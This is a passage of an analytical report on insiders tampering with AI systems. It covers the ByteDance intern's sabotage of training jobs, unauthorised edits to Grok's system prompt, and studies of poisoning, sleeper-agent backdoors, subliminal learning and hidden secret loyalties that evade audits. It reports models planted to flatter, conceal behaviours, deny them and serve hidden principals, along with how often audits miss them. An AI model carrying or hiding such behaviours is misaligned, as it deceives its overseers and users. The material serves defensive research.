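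Limits on Tan's access helped Collin recover from the attack. Only Collin had been able to access the project's original website and code server, so he had somewhere safe to move the project. He still had to review nearly three years of Tan's work, and he published clean versions on 29 May 2024, two months after the backdoor was discovered.

Cleaning a tampered model would be harder than cleaning XZ Utils. Collin could remove the malicious files and keep the honest work around them, but nobody can remove just the effect of one bad example from a set of weights. The safest course for a lab would be to go back to a checkpoint from before the change, repeat the training from there, and do the same for every later model built on the altered one. The lab would also have to find the remaining copies of the altered models. In August 2025, more than a year after the XZ backdoor became public, the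 security company Binarly found at least 35 ready-made Linux system images online that still contained it.

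## Staff who changed AI systems at ByteDance and xAI

Unlike Jia Tan, who altered a program that other people's computers ran, the insiders at ByteDance and xAI altered their own company's systems. Neither insider is known to have stolen anything, and nobody has linked either case to a state. The effects were obvious in both cases. Training jobs kept failing at ByteDance, and xAI's chatbot brought up South African politics with people who had asked about something else. xAI traced its problem to a changed instruction within about a day, but ByteDance's engineers may have needed months to find the cause of theirs.

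### ByteDance's account and the rumours

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of AI models. The company said he had disrupted a research project run by its commercial technology team, where he worked. SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal memo of 5 November. According to the memo, the tampering took place in June and July 2024, and he did it because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources.

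ByteDance reported him to his university and to two industry bodies that deal with corporate fraud. Then it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode. Journalists identified him as Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University.

More extreme versions were already circulating on Chinese social media, where users claimed that the sabotage had hit more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects, online services and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024) reports this denial in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, under a headline that presents $10 million in damage as fact. The word "exaggerated" does not rule out a real loss, and the company later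 claimed about a tenth of the $10 million.

Several reports also called the target a large language model. Mo and Goh, for example, described an alleged attack on ByteDance's infrastructure for training such models. However, the projects that Tian's former colleagues have since named generate images and video.

### What Tian denies and what he now admits

A company insider told Yicai that Tian at first denied everything, and that he blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation. Chen cites a similar claim in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, that Tian's repeated denials led the company to sue. Both accounts come from ByteDance's side.

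On a podcast on 12 October 2026, he admitted stopping or stalling another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days. He said this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had failed to deal with it. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had GPT write the program he used, and that none of his actions amounted to "poisoning".

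Tian denies that he wanted the GPUs for himself, harmed anyone else's research, or ever blamed another person. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese column that compares the competing accounts, he says he got the company's approval before going to the police to find out who was writing about him online.

Nobody now disputes that he interfered with a colleague's work, but accounts differ on how long he did it, what methods he used, whose work he affected and why he did it.

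### What his former colleagues allege

Soon after the podcast, a detailed rebuttal by people who had worked on the affected projects began to circulate. The Chinese news site report 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) names three people who vouched for it and reports that two of them were joint first authors of Goku, ByteDance's video-generation project. 字母榜 counts five names. They are much better witnesses than the anonymous users of 2024, but they are describing sabotage of their own work. No court has confirmed their claims, and Tian had not replied to them by mid-October.

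Tian's accusers say the trouble began in March 2024 and lasted until the end of July. The first target was allegedly LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used no more than 100 GPUs. They accuse Tian of altering the weights of a ready-made text model that LlamaGen relied on. One of the project's authors solved the problem by downloading a fresh copy of the model, but nobody worked out what had been wrong with the old one.

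If this is true, it is the closest case in the public record to an insider at an AI company tampering with weights. It is still very different from altering a frontier model, since the file was a copy of a public model in a small research project and the alleged result was poor training, not a hidden loyalty. The alteration would also have been easy to detect by comparing the file's hash with that of the published original, even if nobody understood its effect.

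They say the main target from May was Goku, which was getting a growing share of the company's GPUs. At first its training stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and then the loss kept jumping so sharply that experiments became meaningless. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over.

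It may seem strange that they didn't suspect sabotage, but large training jobs often fail for innocent reasons. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one interruption for every

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 hours of GPU time

so a job on 1,000 similar GPUs would stop by accident about every 51 hours. Goku's size isn't public, but Tian's own project reportedly used over a thousand GPUs, and Goku is said to have started with about as many. An interruption every day or two would therefore have looked like ordinary bad luck. One every three hours is 17 times the accidental rate, which is hard to blame on hardware, though bugs in a new project's code could still explain it. A team that keeps count of its failures per GPU-hour would at least know when to stop blaming the machines.

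Tian was also in the group looking for the cause. His former colleagues say he attended its meetings, heard which explanations they were testing, and changed his code accordingly. According to a 2024 rumour, he sat in meetings "pretending to be clueless". Jia Tan had a similar advantage at XZ Utils, having caused the bugs and then received the reports about them. A lab investigating unexplained failures might limit at least one line of inquiry to a few people who don't work on the project.

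### How the team found the code

On 30 July, according to the former colleagues, somebody noticed strange code in a standard training library on one machine. The login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used the machine. When the team leader asked him about the code, Tian said he had wanted to study it. Nobody pursued the matter further that day.

The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that looked like tools for disrupting training. The team stopped its other work and compared the files with the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian.

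As at Google and Twitter, access records already existed before anyone thought to check them. They were more useful here because they concerned one altered file on one machine, which only two people could have changed. On a cluster where dozens of engineers share accounts or administrator rights, the same check might not have helped identify who was responsible.

The former colleagues also make an allegation about Tian's own image-generation project. He had put a model on an internal chat server for colleagues to try every day. They say they discovered after his dismissal that it was PixArt, a model anybody could download, and that the one he was supposed to be training was much worse. Testers had noticed outlines of city buildings in the backgrounds of pictures but couldn't explain them. If the allegation is true, a team spent some time evaluating the wrong model and didn't detect the swap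 from the results. That would be a small, crude version of the model swap that worries Banerjee and Aarne.

### What the court decided

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay about 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, roughly 6% of what ByteDance asked for. It rejected the rest of the claim, including the demand for an apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that he had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

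ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was pending in mid-October 2026. The judgment has not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges thought the interference had lasted ten days or two months. Meanwhile, Tian has won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and raised nearly $30 million for a company valued at $200 million, so the case gives little reason to expect legal and professional consequences to deter other insiders.

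### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's trouble was with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives along with each user's message. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on the social network X, so thousands of strangers can see when its behaviour changes.

In February 2025, users who got Grok to display its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

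The second change came at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted by IT-Online. Users noticed first, and Grok was back to normal after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

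xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt. It admitted that somebody had "circumvented" this process, as TechCentral (2025) reports, but did not explain how. Nor did it say what had happened to those responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI has never published the person's name. Grok itself offered users a version of the instruction, but chatbots often invent such details. Without knowing whether the person used a forgotten permission, an emergency procedure or a colleague's approval, other labs can't learn much from the failure.

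xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

### Whether the promises held

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

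xAI did not call this change unauthorised, so it doesn't show that another employee got round the review. Reviewers may have approved the update without realising what it would do. The instructions were short and in plain English, and xAI still needed experiments to identify the ones that caused the trouble. The monitoring looks worse. Staff noticed the offensive answers on the morning of 8 July, by xAI's own account, and Grok presumably went on posting for hours after that.

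Publishing the prompt would not necessarily have helped either, because the old instructions came in through another part of the software. A prompt on GitHub informs the public only if it matches what the running model receives. XZ Utils had the same weakness, since the published package differed from the public repository.

Some later incidents had little to do with staff. In August 2026, users wrote abuse about Musk in their profiles, and Grok repeated it when they asked. No employee had changed anything, so stricter review of employees' changes could not have prevented this. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI.

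A harder case to judge came some months after the July incident, when Grok started to rank Musk above Isaac Newton and even Jesus. Musk blamed some of Grok's controversial answers on users who had set out to provoke them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'*. The flattery could come from a prompt, from post-training or from users, and outsiders can check only the prompt, and only if xAI publishes the one it actually uses. In May 2025, the researcher Renée DiResta had already suggested in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publishing prompts might be "transparency theater", and asked companies to disclose the changes they make in post-training as well.

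### Why a prompt is easier to repair than a set of weights

A model processes its system prompt with every request, so a bad instruction takes effect at the next request after someone adds it and stops affecting new conversations as soon as an engineer deletes it. The weights don't change. Any colleague who opens the file can read the instruction, or find it by comparing the file with an earlier version.

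Altered weights have no such line to find or delete. Comparing them with an earlier checkpoint would show that nearly all the values had changed, as happens in any legitimate training run.

A lab can also restore an older model quickly if it has kept one from before the change. The usual problem is that the lab doesn't know when the change happened.

xAI found its faulty lines by removing instructions and watching how the answers changed, which takes minutes for each attempt. To do the same with training data, a lab has to train again without the suspected examples. Suppose that a single bad example is hidden among 100,000 in a post-training set. By leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time, the lab would need about

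log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 training runs

to find it. At a day per run, this would take two and a half weeks. The search works only if the lab already knows what bad behaviour to test for, and it becomes much harder if many altered examples work together, because leaving out half of them may change nothing. For pre-training, where one run can take months, the method is out of the question.

### Effects that people can see and effects they can't

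Grok's users could see that something was wrong without any special knowledge. Goku's engineers could see it too, but they worked through a long list of innocent explanations one by one. A visible effect therefore guarantees little more than that somebody will start looking.

Both insiders also made changes that were bound to attract attention, whether or not they meant to. Someone who wanted to influence Grok's users discreetly could have picked a rarer subject and a milder slant. Even then, the instruction would have been in a file that colleagues could read. A backdoor in the weights is harder to detect because ordinary use doesn't reveal it and there is no text to inspect.

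ByteDance and xAI investigated because something had visibly broken, and the public heard about it because people were already discussing the incidents on social media. A successful hidden change would prompt neither an investigation nor public discussion, so the public cases are weak evidence of how often such changes happen.

The cases do show that insiders can interfere with AI systems without help from a foreign intelligence service. Even by his own account, an intern at ByteDance, who was not among its most privileged staff, could interfere with colleagues' training jobs. Somebody at xAI could change what a public chatbot told its users without passing the review.

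### Whether US law covers an employee who alters a model

The Beijing court handled Tian's case under his contract. TechNode reported in 2024 that ByteDance might also pursue criminal charges, but there has been no news of charges since. In the United States, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Banerjee and Aarne call untested against staff who subvert models.

Some of the Act's offences are hard to apply to insiders. One is obtaining information by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not committed this offence, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer who changes a dataset that he is allowed to edit could make the same argument.

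Another offence looks more promising for prosecutors. It covers anyone who intentionally causes damage "without authorization" by sending code or commands to a computer. Whether the company permitted the damage matters more than whether it let the person log in. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's backups and other files before he quit. Thomas argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the judges said this did not authorise that kind of harm.

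A more recent conviction supports the same conclusion. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, lost some of his responsibilities in a 2018 reorganisation. He then planted code that crashed the company's servers, and code that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it in September 2019, and thousands of people could not log in. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

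Lu's case therefore partly answers the question, at least for sabotage. The case of an American employee who deliberately crashed training jobs for two months would look a lot like Lu's, and the wasted GPU time would make a loss easy to prove.

Subversion is harder to fit under the Act. Lu's victims could not log in, but a model with a backdoor still runs and passes its tests. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, and a prosecutor could argue that a secret change to a model impairs its integrity even if nobody notices. That seems a natural reading, though no court has had to apply the definition to weights. The prosecutor would also have to prove intent, and one bad edit among hundreds of good ones can pass for a mistake. The xAI employee who thought his February change would help presumably did not intend to damage anything.

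If the employee works for a foreign government, the Economic Espionage Act may also apply, since it forbids altering a trade secret without authority as well as copying it. But prosecutors would again have to prove that the employee intended to benefit a foreign state or knew he would. They convinced the jury in Ding's case, but the judge overturned those convictions.

Neither law is much use against a chief executive. If he orders engineers to give a model a hidden loyalty, his lawyers will say the company authorised the change. Prosecutors might then have to argue that he defrauded the company's shareholders or the customers who bought the model.

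## Experiments on altered training data and on finding the result

The changes at ByteDance and xAI were visible, and there is no public case of an employee planting a hidden behaviour in a frontier model. The evidence on whether an employee could do so comes from experiments in which researchers alter the training data of a smaller model, measure what it learns, and then test whether an auditor can find what they planted.

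### How few examples a simple backdoor needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice as much.

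The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. These taught the model to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect with perplexity, which follows directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that assigns equal probability to 50 possible next tokens has a perplexity of 50. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text had noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 documents were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

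The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, so about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the share used in one earlier study, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of that length.

The number of documents needed to poison a model barely changed while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. They may well be right, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so their claim is an extrapolation for anything larger.

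The planted behaviour was also very simple. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pre-training. The model only has to learn to link a trigger to a response, and doesn't have to judge when to act or what to do. A model that produces gibberish when triggered might be useful to a saboteur, but it would be of little use to a state that wanted the model to work for it. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviours need more data.

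The researchers also tested two other behaviours. In one experiment, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that the models would otherwise refuse. In both experiments, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the poisoned model still did about as well on ordinary tests as an unpoisoned one.

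The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to a lab worried about insiders, because an employee's advantage over an outsider is greatest with post-training data. Souly and colleagues add that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They note that researchers have studied the practicalities of this much less than the poisoning of web pages.

### Whether larger models learn faster

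In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. In one test the harmful examples taught the model to answer dangerous requests, and in another to be hostile to a particular politician. Only the third test involved a backdoor, with examples that taught the model to write vulnerable code under a certain condition.

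After five passes through the data, larger models had picked up more of the harmful behaviour in the tests on dangerous requests and political bias, and both trends were statistically significant. The backdoor test showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

In one series, Gemma 2, the larger versions learned less than the smaller ones, which is the opposite of the trend. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant in all three tests, but leaving out a series after seeing its results is a poor way to test a trend. Knowing why Gemma 2 was different would be more useful. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its training method may be the reason, or that the smallest version was unusually easy to poison.

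They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models through the company's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned close to the maximum political bias. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were harmful. OpenAI disabled some of the fine-tuned models after its checks found that they had become harmful, which suggests that a developer can catch crude poisoning by testing the resulting model. The lowest share of harmful examples in any test was 0.5%, thousands of times the share used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models, so each study provides little evidence about the other's conditions.

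### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviours, or backdoors, in models and then gave the models safety training. According to a summary by Lamerton and Roger in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), backdoors could survive the safety training, and training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour could hide a backdoor without removing it. The backdoors were also harder to remove from larger models. These results worried many people because they suggested that a lab could train a compromised model as usual and end up with one that only looked safe.

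However, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pre-training, so their experiment is weaker evidence about poisoned web text. Later evidence on whether backdoors from pre-training persist is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which gibberish backdoors from pre-training seemed to survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In their own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied between runs for reasons they could not identify. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

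### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's trait from training data that doesn't mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. A reviewer who reads the training examples could therefore miss a harmful one because it doesn't look harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. For example, the researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes developed the same fondness for cats.

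*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that both had started from the same weights. An employee who can run the lab's models can meet this condition, but an outsider who wants to poison a closed model normally can't. Later work has loosened this condition somewhat. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent between models with the same origin, but Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that it can also happen between different models.

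Other researchers have confirmed the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that its strength depended on the trait, the task and the model. Alibaba's Qwen showed a much larger effect than Google's Gemma, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a study in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, a lab that trains all the weights may be at less risk, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

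It is also unclear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teacher in the usual experiment likes the thing in question, so the results don't show whether the student has acquired the liking or just a tendency to bring the subject up. The difference matters a lot for a secret loyalty, because a model that only mentions a country too often is a nuisance that its developer would probably notice.

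### How well auditors find a planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal that it did so. They then held a contest in which four teams, who didn't know the model's objective, tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Lamerton and Roger write that auditors in this kind of contest have different degrees of access, and that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. In a separate contest, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models that deliberately performed below their ability, the kind of model a saboteur would want. Black-box access, which lets an auditor talk to a model but not look inside it, wasn't enough.

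White-box methods examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In an early success, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that linear probes, simple formulas that sort these numbers into two groups, could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Lamerton and Roger, it is still an open question whether probes would work on a model trained specifically to resist detection, as a competent attacker's model presumably would be.

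A contest with human teams is expensive, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained all the models not to confess to these behaviours.

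The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, but in some cases they helped the agent find a behaviour much more often. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up, and in one version the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, it noticed in 8 of 16. Another behaviour resembles favouritism towards a particular party, because the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with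 everyone else. The default agent rarely found this behaviour. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the behaviour in. It averaged 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and no tool helped much with the hardest group. A lab that tests its auditors only on easy models could therefore become much too confident.

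These figures could understate or overstate how well a real audit would work. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and a stronger agent would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often misread good evidence, which better models may do less often. But the agent knew that every model contained a planted behaviour, whereas a lab's auditors wouldn't know whether there was anything to find and would have to decide when to stop looking. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those with more diffuse origins.

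### A narrow secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. They trained the models to do this only in a narrow kind of conversation and to behave normally otherwise. In new conversations of that kind, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. In similar conversations that were not meant to trigger it, it appeared at most once in 40.

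For comparison, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. It learned this completely within 896 examples. The loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, so it needed

60,000 ÷ 896 ≈ 67 times as many examples

This is the best available measurement of how much harder a loyalty is to plant than a trigger. But the loyalty was still close to a backdoor on the scales that Kwon and colleagues propose, since the model responded to one kind of conversation with one kind of behaviour. Training a model to make its own plans for its principal might take far more data.

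Adding clean data did not remove the loyalty. Three more models were trained on data in which between 3% and 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, and the behaviour still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to. As in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples seems to have mattered more than their share of the data.

The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques, varying how much the auditors knew. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, even if they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew whose interests the model served, the techniques exposed the loyalty in 0 to 17% of responses, and direct questions worked best overall.

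That last result is better for auditors than it looks, because the rates are for single responses. If a direct question exposes the loyalty 10% of the time, an auditor who asks 30 times has a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of seeing it at least once, provided the answers are independent. The untrained models gave no false positives in this part of the study. In the three diluted models, however, no technique worked in more than one response out of 30.

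So an auditor needs the right name, and perhaps the right situation as well. Banerjee's idea of testing a model for loyalty to each plausible principal runs into a problem of numbers here. Suppose that an auditor has his shortlist of 25 people, considers 100 kinds of situation and runs 20 automated audits for each combination, the number Lamerton and Roger used. That makes

25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 audits

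which a frontier lab could perhaps afford. With Banerjee's wider list of 2,000 people it makes 4 million. Lamerton and Roger think auditors would have to narrow the search by asking who is likely to attack and in what situations a loyalty would be useful.

Even an auditor with full knowledge needs a clean model for comparison. Petri, an automated auditor, drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models when it was given both the name and the situation. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal, because small models will agree to a lot when pushed.

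### Looking at the data and the weights instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to seven conversations from the set with 12.5% poisoned data, and five of those were poisoned. It gave the top rating to three from the set with about 3%, and one of those was poisoned.

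They conclude that monitoring the data is a good first line of defence, since a single correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. But the numbers are very small. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first set would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. The poisoned conversations also encouraged violence, which a monitor should detect much more easily than a preference for one country's suppliers.

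Some poisoned data has passed filters that were set up specifically to detect it. An insider may also target the classifier that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. Bowers and colleagues (2026) reported that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in such a classifier. An insider might find it easier to reach the classifier's training data than the model's, if the lab guards it less closely.

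A lab can also compare a model before and after a training run. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent with access to these traces could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the change in the student model's weights, without using the data that caused the change. This gives a lab an advantage over an outside auditor, provided the lab has kept the earlier checkpoint. It is less clear how well the comparison works after a large post-training run that legitimately changes hundreds of things at once.

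### Whether data alone can instil a loyalty

Researchers disagree about how far these results generalize. Some expect a lasting loyalty to be much harder to plant than a backdoor, because the attacker specifies a backdoor's behavior in advance, whereas loyalty has to guide the model's behavior in situations the attacker never foresaw. They expect loyalty to need a lot of training data, and the 67-fold difference in Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports this view.

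The more examples an insider poisons, the more likely the lab is to notice. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 random examples from a post-training set of a million. If 896 are poisoned, the reviewer has about a 4% chance of reading at least one. If 60,000 (6%) are poisoned, the chance is over 95%.

Others reply that a capable model has already learned most of what it needs, including who the Chinese Communist Party is, what the party wants and how a secret sympathiser would behave, because its pre-training data is full of propagandists, advertisers and people with hidden agendas. A short prompt is enough to make a model play such a part. If training only has to attach a familiar role to a condition, it might take little more data than training in a trigger does, and less still for a model that has learned more beforehand. Work by Betley and colleagues (2025), which Lamerton and Roger cite, supports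 this view because backdoors emerged from training examples that were each harmless.

The first camp replies that playing a part when asked is different from pursuing a goal over months without prompting, and that naming a favourite country is different from both. Nobody has shown a model acquiring the sustained, unprompted kind of loyalty from a small amount of data.

The existing measurements can't settle the argument. Lamerton and Roger used the same size of training set for all three versions of Qwen and got nearly the same result each time, but they did not report the smallest number of examples that would have worked at each model size. If that number fell steeply as models grew, the second camp would be right. If it stayed near 60,000, the first would have a strong case. Measuring this number would be fairly cheap for open models, and a lab could do the same for larger ones.

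### Who has the advantage

The evidence favours the view that a full loyalty is hard to plant in today's models. Whether that will last depends partly on what defenders do. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards and adapt. A defender can also spend more on computing than most attackers. A loyalty meant to outlast one model has to reach its successors through the lab's own training process, which the lab can monitor.

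Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that these advantages depend on the lab's security. If a lab tracks all its training data, audits its models and prevents anyone from swapping them, Forethought expects the defender to have a strong advantage. Without the data tracking, it expects the attacker to be in a much stronger position. If people can also swap models, an attacker doesn't need to poison any data, and the dispute about how many examples it takes to instill a loyalty becomes irrelevant. Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently in this last situation.

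In January 2026 Forethought also wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's audits repeatedly missed one in much smaller models. That result counts against the claim, at least for a loyalty that appears only in a narrow kind of conversation. In its note, Forethought calls loyalties triggered by a password very hard for audits to catch. An auditor would have many more chances to see a loyalty that is active all the time, but an attacker can choose the narrow kind and may accept less influence for a better chance of staying hidden.

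### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments altered a production model in the way an employee could. The experiments on OpenAI's models came closest, but the researchers fine-tuned a finished product as customers, through a public service. An employee would have more access and could alter a model before its release, and customers would then receive the altered model as the official version.

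The experiments also leave out most of post-training. Lamerton and Roger audited their models straight after planting the loyalty, with no further training in between. A frontier model goes through several more stages, including long periods of training that reward it for solving problems. These stages might gradually remove a loyalty, or strengthen it if acting on it happened to earn rewards. Bowen and colleagues, Lamerton and Roger, and Sheshadri and colleagues all used LoRA or a variant of it on their open models, and a lab that trains all the weights could get different results in either direction.

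The largest gap is that the experiments didn't reproduce an insider's situation. In every experiment, the researchers gave the attacker the ability to change the data, and no colleague reviewed the change, asked why a dataset had grown by 60,000 conversations or noticed an unexplained training run. An actual employee would have to get past such colleagues. He might also know how the lab audits its models and could practise against the same tests, which an outsider can't do. Forethought lists this as an open question and suggests that labs may need to keep some details of their audits from most of their staff.

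Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would be more informative if one attacker had an ordinary employee's account and the colleagues who review changes did not know about them.

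## Access limits, code review and two-person approval at AI labs

In the poisoning experiments, nothing prevented the attacker from changing the data. At a lab, an employee needs permission to edit a dataset, may also need a colleague's approval, and usually leaves a record. Software companies have long used such controls. Whether they protect a model from tampering depends on whether the lab applies them to training data and training runs or only to finished weights. Most of what has been published so far is about finished weights.

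### Five levels for theft and none for tampering

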